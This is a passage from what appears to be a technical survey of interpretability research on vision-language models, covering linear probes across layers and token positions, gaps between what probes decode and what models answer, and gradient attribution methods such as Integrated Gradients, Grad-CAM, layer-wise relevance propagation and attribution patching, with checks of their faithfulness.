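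Probes can decode some information more easily once the model has processed the question. When the truck was close, chance-corrected accuracy for its indicator lights jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. The probes in these layers used both the last position and the averaged image tokens. The jump more likely comes from the last position, which can draw on both the question and the arrangement of the tokens.

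Counting improved in the same part of the model. For pedestrians ten metres away, corrected accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16. But the language model could not make the truck's indicators readable at 20 metres or more, apparently because the encoder had not kept enough detail. Orientation showed no similar jump, even at five and ten metres, where Ovis2.5-2B's encoder had kept the information. The failure with orientation therefore seems to lie in the language model for nearby objects and to begin in the encoder for distant ones.

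In Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams, probe accuracy across the question rose sharply at the words that name the node or the arrow, as the causal mask would suggest. Probes could recover the two counts from the first word onwards. They could also recover the arrow's direction from the question's words up to the final layer, although they could not recover it from any single image patch. They detected whether a two-arrow path existed only slightly better than chance, though over many layers.

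Part of this pattern reversed with flowcharts. The team edited charts from an existing dataset, FlowVQA, and ran Qwen3-VL-8B on them. Probes detected every tested property, including those of the arrows, with above-chance accuracy in the encoder and at the image tokens. But at the question's words, probes could detect the arrow's direction and existence only in intermediate layers, and the signal faded before the last layer. The model answered correctly 50.0% of the time for direction and 53.0% for existence, with chance at 50%.

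The fading may help to explain those answers, but the researchers evaluated the probes for node and arrow properties only on variations of a single flowchart, and always asked about the same pair of boxes, "Return True" and "End". They list text labels, image resolution and layout as possible reasons why the results differ from those for the plain diagrams.

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) compared token positions using documents and other images that require reading. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma3-27B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B on four kinds of yes/no question: simple visual attributes ("Is the background black?"), the spelling of a word in the image, the type of a highlighted page element, and comparisons within a chart ("Is Pale Green the minimum?"). At every layer, they trained separate probes on the average of the image tokens, of the question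 tokens and of all tokens, and on the last position. Each task had 100,000 training and 10,000 test examples, except the chart task, which had somewhat fewer.

Probes on the last token position were the most accurate in most cases, though their accuracy was low in the early layers and climbed steeply later. Probes on the question's tokens were often the most accurate in the early layers, but their accuracy then declined. Probes on the image tokens mostly stayed near chance (50%).

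The image tokens may still contain the information despite the last figure. The same chart can have the answer "yes" for pale green and "no" for another colour. Image tokens placed before the question carry no information about which colour it will name, so a probe that reads only those tokens cannot determine the answer. Kawasaki and colleagues list both this ordering and averaging as possible causes. Yoshida and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about the same nodes every time, so the labels depended only on the image.

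### Probes that outperform the model's answers

In several of these studies, a probe recovers the correct answer far more often than the model gives it. The gap is widest for motion, where a probe at the last position of LLaVA-Video-7B recovered the direction with 95.3% accuracy, but the model chose the right option 27.6% of the time. Prompts that asked the model to reason about locations step by step, or that added visual aids such as a coordinate grid, raised the model's accuracy to 34.7% at best.

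The model's task was harder than the probe's because the model had to select a letter from four options in random order, while the probe only had to identify the direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the direction but fails to connect it to the right option. The lettered format cannot fully explain the failure, since the model also failed when it could answer in free text.

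Fine-tuning closed the gap on simple videos. The team kept the encoder fixed and trained the projector and small added components in the language model on 100,000 synthetic videos, after which the model correctly answered 99.7% of questions about new videos of the same kind. Direction had probably been too rare in the original training for the model to learn the connection, since the team estimates that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's main training set depend on direction. The gap partly returned with less familiar images, reaching 12.1 percentage points for cut-out photographs of objects moving over real scenes.

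Kawasaki and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers with those of the best probe at the last position, before and after fine-tuning all layers of the language model on each task.

| Task | Answers, before (%) | Best probe, before (%) | Answers, after (%) | Best probe, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 96.6 |
| Spelling of a word | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 84.4 |
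| Type of page element | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Comparison in a chart | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 72.2 |

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. At the final layer, after normalisation, the model and a probe both apply a linear test to the same hidden state $h$. If the model answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, the two tests are

$$(e_1 - e_0)\cdot h > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot h + b > 0$$

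where $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two answers. The probe fits $w$ and $b$ to as many as 100,000 labelled examples of exactly this task, while the model has to rely on whatever it learned before. A model that leans too strongly towards "yes" can score poorly even if its hidden states separate the two cases well, because it lacks the probe's adjustable $b$.

Fine-tuning, which gives the model similar practice, cut the gap for visual attributes from 24.8 to 4.3 points, but the gap for spelling fell only from 25.4 to 16.3. Fine-tuning only some layers sometimes worked better. Training the middle layers and then the lower ones raised accuracy on visual attributes to 95.6%, with a gap of 2.5 points.

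The choice of examples also matters. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only cases that the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered wrongly, which discarded 78% of the samples. If the 32-billion-parameter model has the same weaknesses, this selection lowers the accuracy of its answers. The false alternatives in the spelling task were also the smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". Many of these are not real words, so a probe might detect them from the question alone. Probes on the question's tokens are highly accurate in early layers, which is consistent with this.

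The diagram study also used fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues trained only the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B, on 4,900 examples covering all eleven properties.

| Property | Chance (%) | Answers, before (%) | Answers, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| Shape of node A | 20.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 |
| Arrows entering A | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| Arrows leaving A | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 |
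| Arrow colour | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| Arrow style | 50.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 |
| Arrow existence | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| Arrow direction | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Two-arrow path | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| Nodes labelled A | 20.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| All arrows | 20.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 |

Answers about direction improved by 17 points, while probe accuracy in the language model hardly changed. This suggests that the fine-tuned model made better use of information it already had, although the team notes that linear probes could have missed non-linear changes. Performance on paths improved little until the researchers also trained the encoder, which raised accuracy to 68.0%. The encoder may therefore have been part of the problem for paths.

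As with motion, the original training data may explain the weakness. Yoshida and colleagues found that only 0.03% and 0.10% of the texts in LLaVA-1.5's two training sets describe the direction of an arrow. They did not examine the training data for the other models.

### Disagreement about the best layer

The studies differ on where in the language model a probe works best. Kawasaki and colleagues found that accuracy at the last position often peaked before the final layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B it rose steeply around layers 12 and 43 of 64, and within each model the steep rises occurred at about the same layers for all four tasks. In the traffic scenes, accuracy also jumped in the middle layers, but for counts it then stayed level to the end. Accuracy for the direction of motion was similar throughout.

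Veikherman and colleagues found that no single layer suits every property. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence for an object's material was strong in the early layers, while evidence for its colour and identity rose sharply near the final layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, evidence for identity rose more gradually.

Much of the disagreement comes from which token position each probe reads. Image tokens already contain visual information when they enter the language model, so it is unsurprising that probe accuracy on them stays flat across layers. The last position starts with no visual information, so accuracy there must rise at some layer if the model is to answer from the image.

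Where probes find information also depends on the pooling method and the task. In the traffic study, which used the same images and models throughout, probes could decode the indicator lights in the encoder when features were averaged by region, but only from the middle of the language model when they were averaged over the whole image. Results for orientation differed from those for the indicators under the same pooling. The six models followed broadly similar patterns, including those trained specifically for spatial reasoning or driving.

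In other comparisons, differences between models are harder to isolate because the studies also differ in how they read the hidden states. Veikherman and colleagues used the logit lens, and a trained probe might find colour in Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a much earlier layer than the lens does.

### Did the probe solve the task itself?

A trained probe may perform some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. In early trials by Yoshida and colleagues, probes for the colour of node A scored 100% on some patches by outputting the colour of whatever node the patch contained, whether or not it was A. The team then added an equal number of diagrams without node A, for which the correct output was "absent". A probe now had to detect node A as well as its colour, and the perfect scores disappeared.

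For each layer, the team reported results from the patch that scored best on the test images, which inflates the result. With 200 test images and a two-class property, the best of several hundred independent but uninformative patches would score about 60%. Properties that exceed 50% by only a few points may therefore not be decodable at all, especially the arrows in the flowcharts.

Other teams used different safeguards. Theodoridis and colleagues tested on an unfamiliar town and real photographs. They also compared the weights of probes for related concepts, such as the presence of a pedestrian and of a barrel, and found them more alike than those for unrelated concepts. For orientation, the similarity never exceeded 0.20, so even the partial successes in probing orientation may depend on details of a particular object. Tartaglini and colleagues held out combinations of coordinates, but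 a probe with two million inputs could still compute the coordinates itself.

Lee and colleagues' result at the last position is harder to attribute to the probe, because the probe reads only a single vector there. It cannot compare frames, so the model must have already combined information from them.

### Estimating how many errors occur despite the evidence

Even a well-controlled probe makes mistakes, so counting the cases where the model answers wrongly but the probe finds the correct answer gives only a rough estimate of how often the model contained the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues addressed this by using a probe with very few adjustable parameters and bounds that account for its mistakes.

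The method applies the logit lens to each image token within the object's outline to rank every word in the vocabulary. For a yellow taxi, a token's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks above six of seven other colours, the score is 6/7, or about 0.86. The method then combines the tokens' scores into one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether evidence for "yellow" is present. Because its input is one number per layer rather than thousands of entries, this classifier has little capacity to memorise images.

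A second probe checks whether the model's internal states distinguish the object's region from the rest of the image. The evidence counts as present only if both probes succeed. The study used 6,074 photographs and questions about colour, material and shape. The best combination, which used attention weights for the object and word rankings for the attribute, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

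Let $\mu$ be the true share of the model's errors in which the evidence was present, and let $m$ be the share in which the probe finds none. Suppose that when evidence is truly absent, the probe correctly finds none with probability $q$. Errors without evidence make up $1-\mu$ of the total, so they alone contribute $(1-\mu)q$ to $m$. Any evidence that the probe overlooks can only increase $m$. Hence

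$$m \geq (1-\mu)\,q \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \mu \geq 1 - \frac{m}{q}$$

The researchers cannot observe $q$ directly because they don't know which errors truly lack evidence. They add noise to the object in each image that the model got wrong and measure how often the probe now finds no evidence. They call the noisy image $X_-$ and use the resulting rate, written here as $q_-$, in place of $q$. The bound is valid if $q_-$ is no larger than $q$. This is plausible when the noise is mild, because many noisy images still contain some evidence, which the probe should find.

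For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the estimate of 84.4% makes $m$ 0.156, and the lower bound of 77.5% corresponds to a $q_-$ of about 0.69:

$$1 - \frac{0.156}{0.693} \approx 0.775$$

The researchers derive the lower bound for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same way. For the upper bound, they do the opposite and blur everything in the image except the object. This made the probe only slightly more likely to find evidence, so the upper bound provides little information.

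The result depends on the strength of the noise. The team chose a level of 30% on validation images because it weakened the evidence without changing the correct answer. This level also gives a more cautious lower bound than stronger noise does. At 90%, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors, which would raise the bound to about 83%.

A more serious risk is that the probe responds to what is typical of an object. If the encoder recognises a banana but not its colour, the word "yellow" may still rank highly because most bananas are yellow, which would be false evidence that the encoder represents the colour. Heavy enough noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so this false evidence would disappear, making $q_-$ larger than $q$ and the lower bound too high. Testing the probe on objects with unusual colours, such as blue bananas, would show how often this happens.

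The definition of "present" also favours the view that models fail to use what they encode. The attribute probe receives the object's outline from human annotations, while the model has to locate the object from the question. Some of the 77.5% may therefore be cases where the colour was available at the right tokens but the model used the wrong ones. Veikherman and colleagues reasonably count these as failures to use the evidence, but fixing them might require better localisation rather than better use of colour.

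## How gradient attribution is calculated

Gradient attribution, unlike a probe, works backwards from the model's answer. Researchers choose one number that the model computes, called the target, and estimate how much each pixel, image token, word or hidden state contributed to it. This requires no labelled images or second classifier, but several methods need a baseline input for comparison. The choice of target and the choice of baseline can both change the result.

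### Choosing the target

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that gradient methods usually explain a single number, such as one logit or the log-likelihood of one token. For the question about the taxi's colour, the simplest target is $z_{\text{yellow}}$, the logit for "yellow". *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses the logit of whichever token the model ranks highest at the last position.

Attribution for a single logit can be misleading, because the model's choice depends only on differences between logits. Suppose a patch showing the taxi's roof sign adds 2 to the logits for both "yellow" and "red". The patch contributes strongly to $z_{\text{yellow}}$ but doesn't affect which of the two words scores higher, so its contribution to the target $z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{red}}$ is zero. This target is used to find the patches that made "yellow" score higher than "red", and different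 patches may have made it score higher than "green".

If the model answers "red" when the correct answer is "yellow", researchers can use the logit for "red" to look for what supported the mistake, or the logit for "yellow" to look for evidence that favored the correct answer but was outweighed.

The log-probability of "yellow" compares the word with the whole vocabulary. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{yellow}} = \nabla z_{\text{yellow}} - \sum_w p_w \nabla z_w$$

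where $w$ runs over all tokens. If only "yellow" and "red" have any appreciable probability, this equals $(1 - p_{\text{yellow}})$ times the gradient of the logit difference. At a probability of 0.99, the gradients are a hundredth of the size, although the answer may depend just as much on the image. The ranking of tokens stays the same within that image, but comparing raw scores between confident and uncertain answers would be misleading.

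### Gradient times input

Let $F$ be the target and $x_{ik}$ the $k$th entry of the vector for token $i$. An image token has thousands of entries, so researchers need to combine their gradients $\partial F / \partial x_{ik}$ into one score. The length of the gradient vector measures the token's sensitivity to small changes in any direction. Gradient times input also takes account of the values that the token actually has:

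$$s_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

For a linear function, $s_i$ is exactly what token $i$ adds to the output compared with a vector of zeros. In the earlier invented example, the target was $3h_2$ and $h_2$ was 1 for every image, so $h_2$ scores 3. The colour entry $h_1$ correctly scores 0, because the target does not use it. But the score of 3 compares the taxi with a state in which $h_2$ is zero, which no image produces. Compared with a photograph of a red taxi, $h_2$ contributes nothing, because it is 1 for both images.

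Researchers can calculate these scores for pixels or for image tokens. For pixels, they calculate gradients back through the image encoder, while for image tokens they stop at the language model's input. As with probes, a high score for a token does not prove that the evidence was in the corresponding part of the photograph.

Both the gradient and gradient times input fail when the model's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function equivalent to

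$$f(v) = \min(1, v)$$

Let $v$ be the strength of the evidence for yellow, which is 2 in the photograph and 0 without the evidence. The output is 1 at $v = 2$ and 0 at $v = 0$, so the evidence accounts for the whole output. But the function is flat at $v = 2$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids this failure by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

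$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes single entries and $\alpha$ measures progress along the path. In the example, the path runs from $v = 0$ to $v = 2$. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

The answer matches the change in output, and this holds in general:

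$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the target's values at the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness. To derive it, let $g(\alpha)$ be the target's value at each point on the path from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the real input ($\alpha = 1$). By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over entries of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the corresponding entry of the gradient at that point. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that entry's attribution, so the attributions sum to $g(1) - g(0)$.

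Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how a method divides it among the inputs. For example, if $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the real input is $(1, 3)$, then $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole change of 1. A method from game theory instead raises one input at a time and averages over the two possible orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that any smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same total but may divide it differently.

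Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at $m$ points. In the example, five equally spaced points fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.8$, an error of 20%. With 25 points, the estimate is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error below 5%, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used eight steps. Completeness provides a check that takes almost no extra computation. If the attributions do not add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$, the calculation needs more steps. Individual scores can still be wrong when the total matches, because their errors can cancel.

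### Black, blurred and average baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and gives a target value near zero, and they suggest a black image for image classifiers. With this baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photograph is black. If the question were about a black London cab, Integrated Gradients would therefore give the cab's black pixels no credit for the answer "black". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that any single-colour baseline likewise gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour.

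Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids the need for a fixed colour, but it gives more credit to fine detail because blurring changes edges more than smooth areas. The middle of a large yellow door looks nearly the same after blurring, so it receives little credit. If the model still classifies the taxi as yellow from the blurred copy, the difference in output to be divided among the pixels is also small.

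A baseline made by averaging many images is not a typical image. For ImageNet, the average is a uniform grey, as Sarpong and Commey note, so attributions measured against it miss grey objects. Expected gradients draws many baselines from the training images and averages the resulting attributions. This removes the dependence on one colour, but the calculation needs more samples to converge.

In a vision-language model, replacing the photograph with a black image rarely brings the target score to zero, because the model still receives the question and may favour "yellow" because its training text mentions many yellow taxis. If the logit difference between "yellow" and "red" is 5 with the photograph and 3 with the black image, the image attributions add up to 2. This is useful for isolating the photograph's contribution, provided that the researchers report the score for the black image.

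Researchers who also want to attribute the answer to words must decide how to represent a missing word. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the fixed template, replaces the user's text with a padding token and uses a black image. For navigation models, *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) starts the path from a corrupted observation, in which visual tokens may be blurred and words may be deleted or replaced with antonyms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a zero vector or padding as missing information. Models trained to fill in masked tokens do learn to treat the mask token this way, but most vision-language models are not trained like this.

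### Signed and absolute sums

An attribution is negative when the input lowered the target relative to the baseline. Suppose two image tokens score +3 and −2 and one word scores +1. The signed totals are +1 for both the image and the text, which suggests equal influence. The absolute totals are 5 and 1, which gives the image 83% of the total attribution. The signed sum measures the net effect on the target, while the absolute sum also counts contributions that cancel out.

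To calculate the shares of image and text, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* adds the signed values within each token and then takes the absolute value of each sum. Taking absolute values before adding would give different shares. Adding absolute values across tokens also favours whichever input has more tokens. If each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens had a random error of magnitude 0.01, the errors alone would add 5.76 to the image's total, compared with 0.1 for a ten-word question.

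### Gradient-weighted attention

Hila Chefer and colleagues developed a method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps only positive results. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, which adapts the method to vision-language models, writes this step as

$$G = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial A} \odot A\right)$$

where $A$ is one head's matrix of attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

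The gradient adds a measure of whether the copied information affects the answer. Since a head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$,

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\; v_j \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial o_i}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times input, where the input is what the head copies from position $j$. A blank patch with a weight of 0.5 scores zero if its vector $v_j$ does not affect the target. A patch on the taxi's door with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 4 scores 0.4.

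To follow information through several layers, the method keeps a relevance matrix $R$, in which each position starts with credit only for itself. It averages $G$ over heads to get a matrix $E$ for each layer, then updates

$$R \leftarrow R + E R$$

Suppose the word "taxi" draws on the door patch with a score of 0.5 in one layer, and the last position draws on "taxi" with a score of 0.4 in a later layer. Multiplying the two scores gives the door patch a credit of 0.2 for the answer, even if the last position never attended to the patch directly. Counting this indirect influence matters for LLaVA models because most image information reaches the answer through the question's words.

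The calculation assumes that attention scores multiply along a route and that the feed-forward networks do not change what each position contains. It also discards negative scores, which removes evidence against the answer. Shen reports that noise accumulates across the many layers of current models. GLIMPSE therefore gives more weight to heads whose attention coincides with large positive gradients, and to layers with larger gradients. It is also designed to favour later layers, so any emphasis on them in a GLIMPSE map is partly a result of that design.

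### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM, originally a method for image classifiers, produces a coarse map from one chosen layer. Let $h_{ic}$ be entry $c$ of the vector at image position $i$, with $n$ positions in all. The method averages the gradient for each entry over the whole image and uses the averages as weights:

$$w_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{ic}}, \qquad M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, h_{ic}\Big)$$

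Averaging reduces noise in the gradients, but it assumes that an entry has the same effect on the answer wherever it occurs. This is doubtful when a question is about the taxi on the left and the image has another taxi on the right.

For classifiers, researchers usually calculate the gradients at the last layer that keeps a spatial grid. For a vision-language model, they have to use the image encoder or a layer before the language model's last. In that last layer, the answer's logit depends only on the hidden state at the last position, so the gradients at the image tokens are exactly zero. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) made maps across the language model's layers and compared them with the positions of the counted objects.

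Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the gradient with a rule for sharing out the target's score. Starting from the output, it passes each unit's relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so all intermediate units are scored on a common scale. When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum makes the shares very large, so practical versions add a small stabilising term to the sum.

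Attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depend on the rule used to pass relevance back through each layer. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that compute the same function but receive different LRP attributions. Attention is also difficult to handle because the softmax is not a sum of contributions. Shen notes that simple adaptations of LRP to transformers do not preserve the total attribution. AttnLRP, a variant of the method, adds rules for attention layers. Sarpong and Commey report that a standard version of LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks with only ReLU units and no bias terms.

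### From inputs to hidden states

Gradients can also estimate what would happen if researchers replaced a hidden state with one from another run of the model, an experiment called activation patching. Let run A use the photograph of the yellow taxi and run B a copy in which the taxi is red. The target is $F = z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{red}}$. For one hidden state, with values $h_A$ and $h_B$ in the two runs, a first-order approximation gives

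$$F(h_B) - F(h_A) \approx (h_B - h_A)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right|_{A}$$

The right-hand side is the attribution patching score, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a fast substitute for the real experiment. A large negative score suggests that inserting the state from the red-taxi run would move the model away from "yellow".

Attribution patching is faster than testing each image token separately. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, separate tests of the 576 image tokens at each of the 32 layers would take 18,432 forward passes for one pair of photographs. Attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

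The approximation also has the saturation problem. Let $F(h) = \min(1, h)$, with $h_A = 2$ and $h_B = 0$. The real change in $F$ from run A to run B is −1, but the gradient in run A is 0, so the estimate is 0. If instead $h_A = 0$ and $h_B = 2$, the gradient in run A is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the real change.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which gradient attribution misses important components. When an attention head gives almost all its weight to one position, the gradient through the softmax is close to zero, even if a different state would redirect the attention. Kramár and colleagues therefore recalculate the attention weights for that step instead of approximating them. In other cases, a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, and a small error in estimating either can hide both. To reduce this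 problem, they block the gradient through one layer at a time.

A more general remedy is to average the gradient over points between the two runs. In the saturation example, the average gradient between 2 and 0 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of −2 gives the correct −1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied this method to language models. On many tasks, the sets of components it identified reproduced the model's behaviour better than those identified with a single gradient, although exact patching sometimes did better than both.

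Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used the averaged version on three vision-language models, including Qwen2-VL-7B. They scored attention heads and individual neurons by

$$\left|(a_B - a_A)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right|_{e_i}\right|$$

where $a$ is a component's activation, $F$ is a logit difference and the $e_i$ are $k = 5$ points between the two runs' input embeddings. The absolute value means that the score gives a component's importance but not whether it favours the answer.

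Because the path runs between inputs, one set of passes is enough to score every component. But a component's activation may not follow a straight line as the input changes, and other components change at the same time, so the score remains an approximation no matter how large $k$ is. Averaging along a straight path for one hidden state, with everything else fixed as in run A, would converge to the exact effect but would require separate passes for each state.

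*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires less computation. It calculates ordinary scores for all attention heads, flags the unreliable ones, and adds a second-order term only to those. This term accounts for how the gradient changes, so it helps when the function curves near run A. It would not fix the score in the example above, because the function is flat around $h = 2$ and has no curvature there.

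All these scores depend on the choice of run B. Recolouring the taxi changes only its colour, while substituting an unrelated photograph also changes the objects, layout and lighting. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that such choices change which components a study identifies. They instead look for directions shared by the gradients of paraphrased prompts, which requires no contrasting run, but they tested this method only on two small text models.

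### Deletion and insertion tests

A map that highlights the taxi may look convincing without matching what the model used. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with a network trained on images of handwritten digits, where the top left corner of each image encodes the correct class. The network relied heavily on the corner, but a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced maps that looked more sensible than the correct attribution.

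The deletion test measures an attribution's faithfulness without human judgement. Researchers remove the highest-scored parts of the image first and record the probability of the model's answer after each removal. Suppose the probability of "yellow" is 0.9 for the whole photograph and falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as they remove successive quarters of the image tokens. If they plot probability against the fraction of tokens removed, the area under the curve is 0.275. If removing the same tokens in random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55. The lower area means that removing tokens by score reached the influential ones sooner. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scored parts first, so a higher area is better.

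The test assumes that the probability falls because information was removed, but it may fall because the model was not trained on photographs with grey holes. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. Integrated Gradients has a related weakness, since the half-darkened images on its path are also unnatural.

The way researchers remove pixels can favour one method over another. In a comparison on 1,000 images, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that attributions with a blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Redundancy is also a problem, because removing a few yellow patches may change nothing while others remain, even if the model used all of them.

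One response is to retrain the model on images with the same parts removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute, and the retrained model may learn to use evidence that the original did not use.

Another response is to remove tokens at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this approach. With 576 tokens, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 346 of them, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 115. The first may preserve the answer better simply because it preserves more of the input. Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ to a power $a$, chosen so that

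$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the same retained share for every method. This makes the comparison fairer, but each sampled input still contains some intact vectors and some replaced by zeros, so it does not remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### The randomised-weights check

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. Researchers replace a trained model's weights with random numbers and recalculate the attributions. If they hardly change, they probably reflect edges or other features of the image rather than anything the model learned.

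Some attribution methods clearly fail to reflect changes in the model. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an image classifier, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost the same ranking of pixels as before, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image classifier and compared the maps that the model produces by design before and after. The maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their highest-scored tenth of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight, so comparing ranks is more informative.

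Passing the check shows only that a method responds to the weights, which an inaccurate method can also do. A reasonable method can also fail the check. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructed images in which scattered noise encoded the class, and a reasonable method gave similar maps for an accurate network and a random one. This should rarely happen with ordinary photographs.

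### Answers with many tokens

If the model answers "The taxi is yellow, like most cabs in New York", there is a separate prediction for each token. A natural target for the whole response $y$ is the sum of their log-probabilities,

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. The gradient of this sum is the sum of the tokens' gradients. "Yellow" may depend on the photograph, but "is" follows from grammar and "York" from "New". A map for the whole response therefore mixes several explanations, and the most relevant one may be a small part of the total.

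To explain a single token, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, fix the preceding text and measure only that token's log-probability. They note that the token's map can still resemble the maps for earlier words and punctuation, so they estimate and subtract this shared pattern. They compute their maps with the logit lens, but gradient attribution uses the same target.

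A gradient computed with the earlier text held fixed leaves out part of the image's influence. If the colour of a taxi in the photograph led the model to write "yellow", and "yellow" led it to write "New York", then the colour influenced "New York" through "yellow". An ordinary gradient for "York" treats "yellow" as constant, because choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients do not pass through.

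Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, try to recover these indirect routes. They estimate how much each token contributes to each later one from attention weights and the vectors that attention copies. With these estimates in a rescaled matrix $W$, they add up all routes:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer routes. If a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge", and "badge" contributes 0.4 to the answer, the patch's total contribution with $\gamma = 1$ is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. In one of their examples, a patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution and 2nd by total contribution. The formula assumes that contributions multiply along a route, and $\gamma$ is chosen rather than measured.

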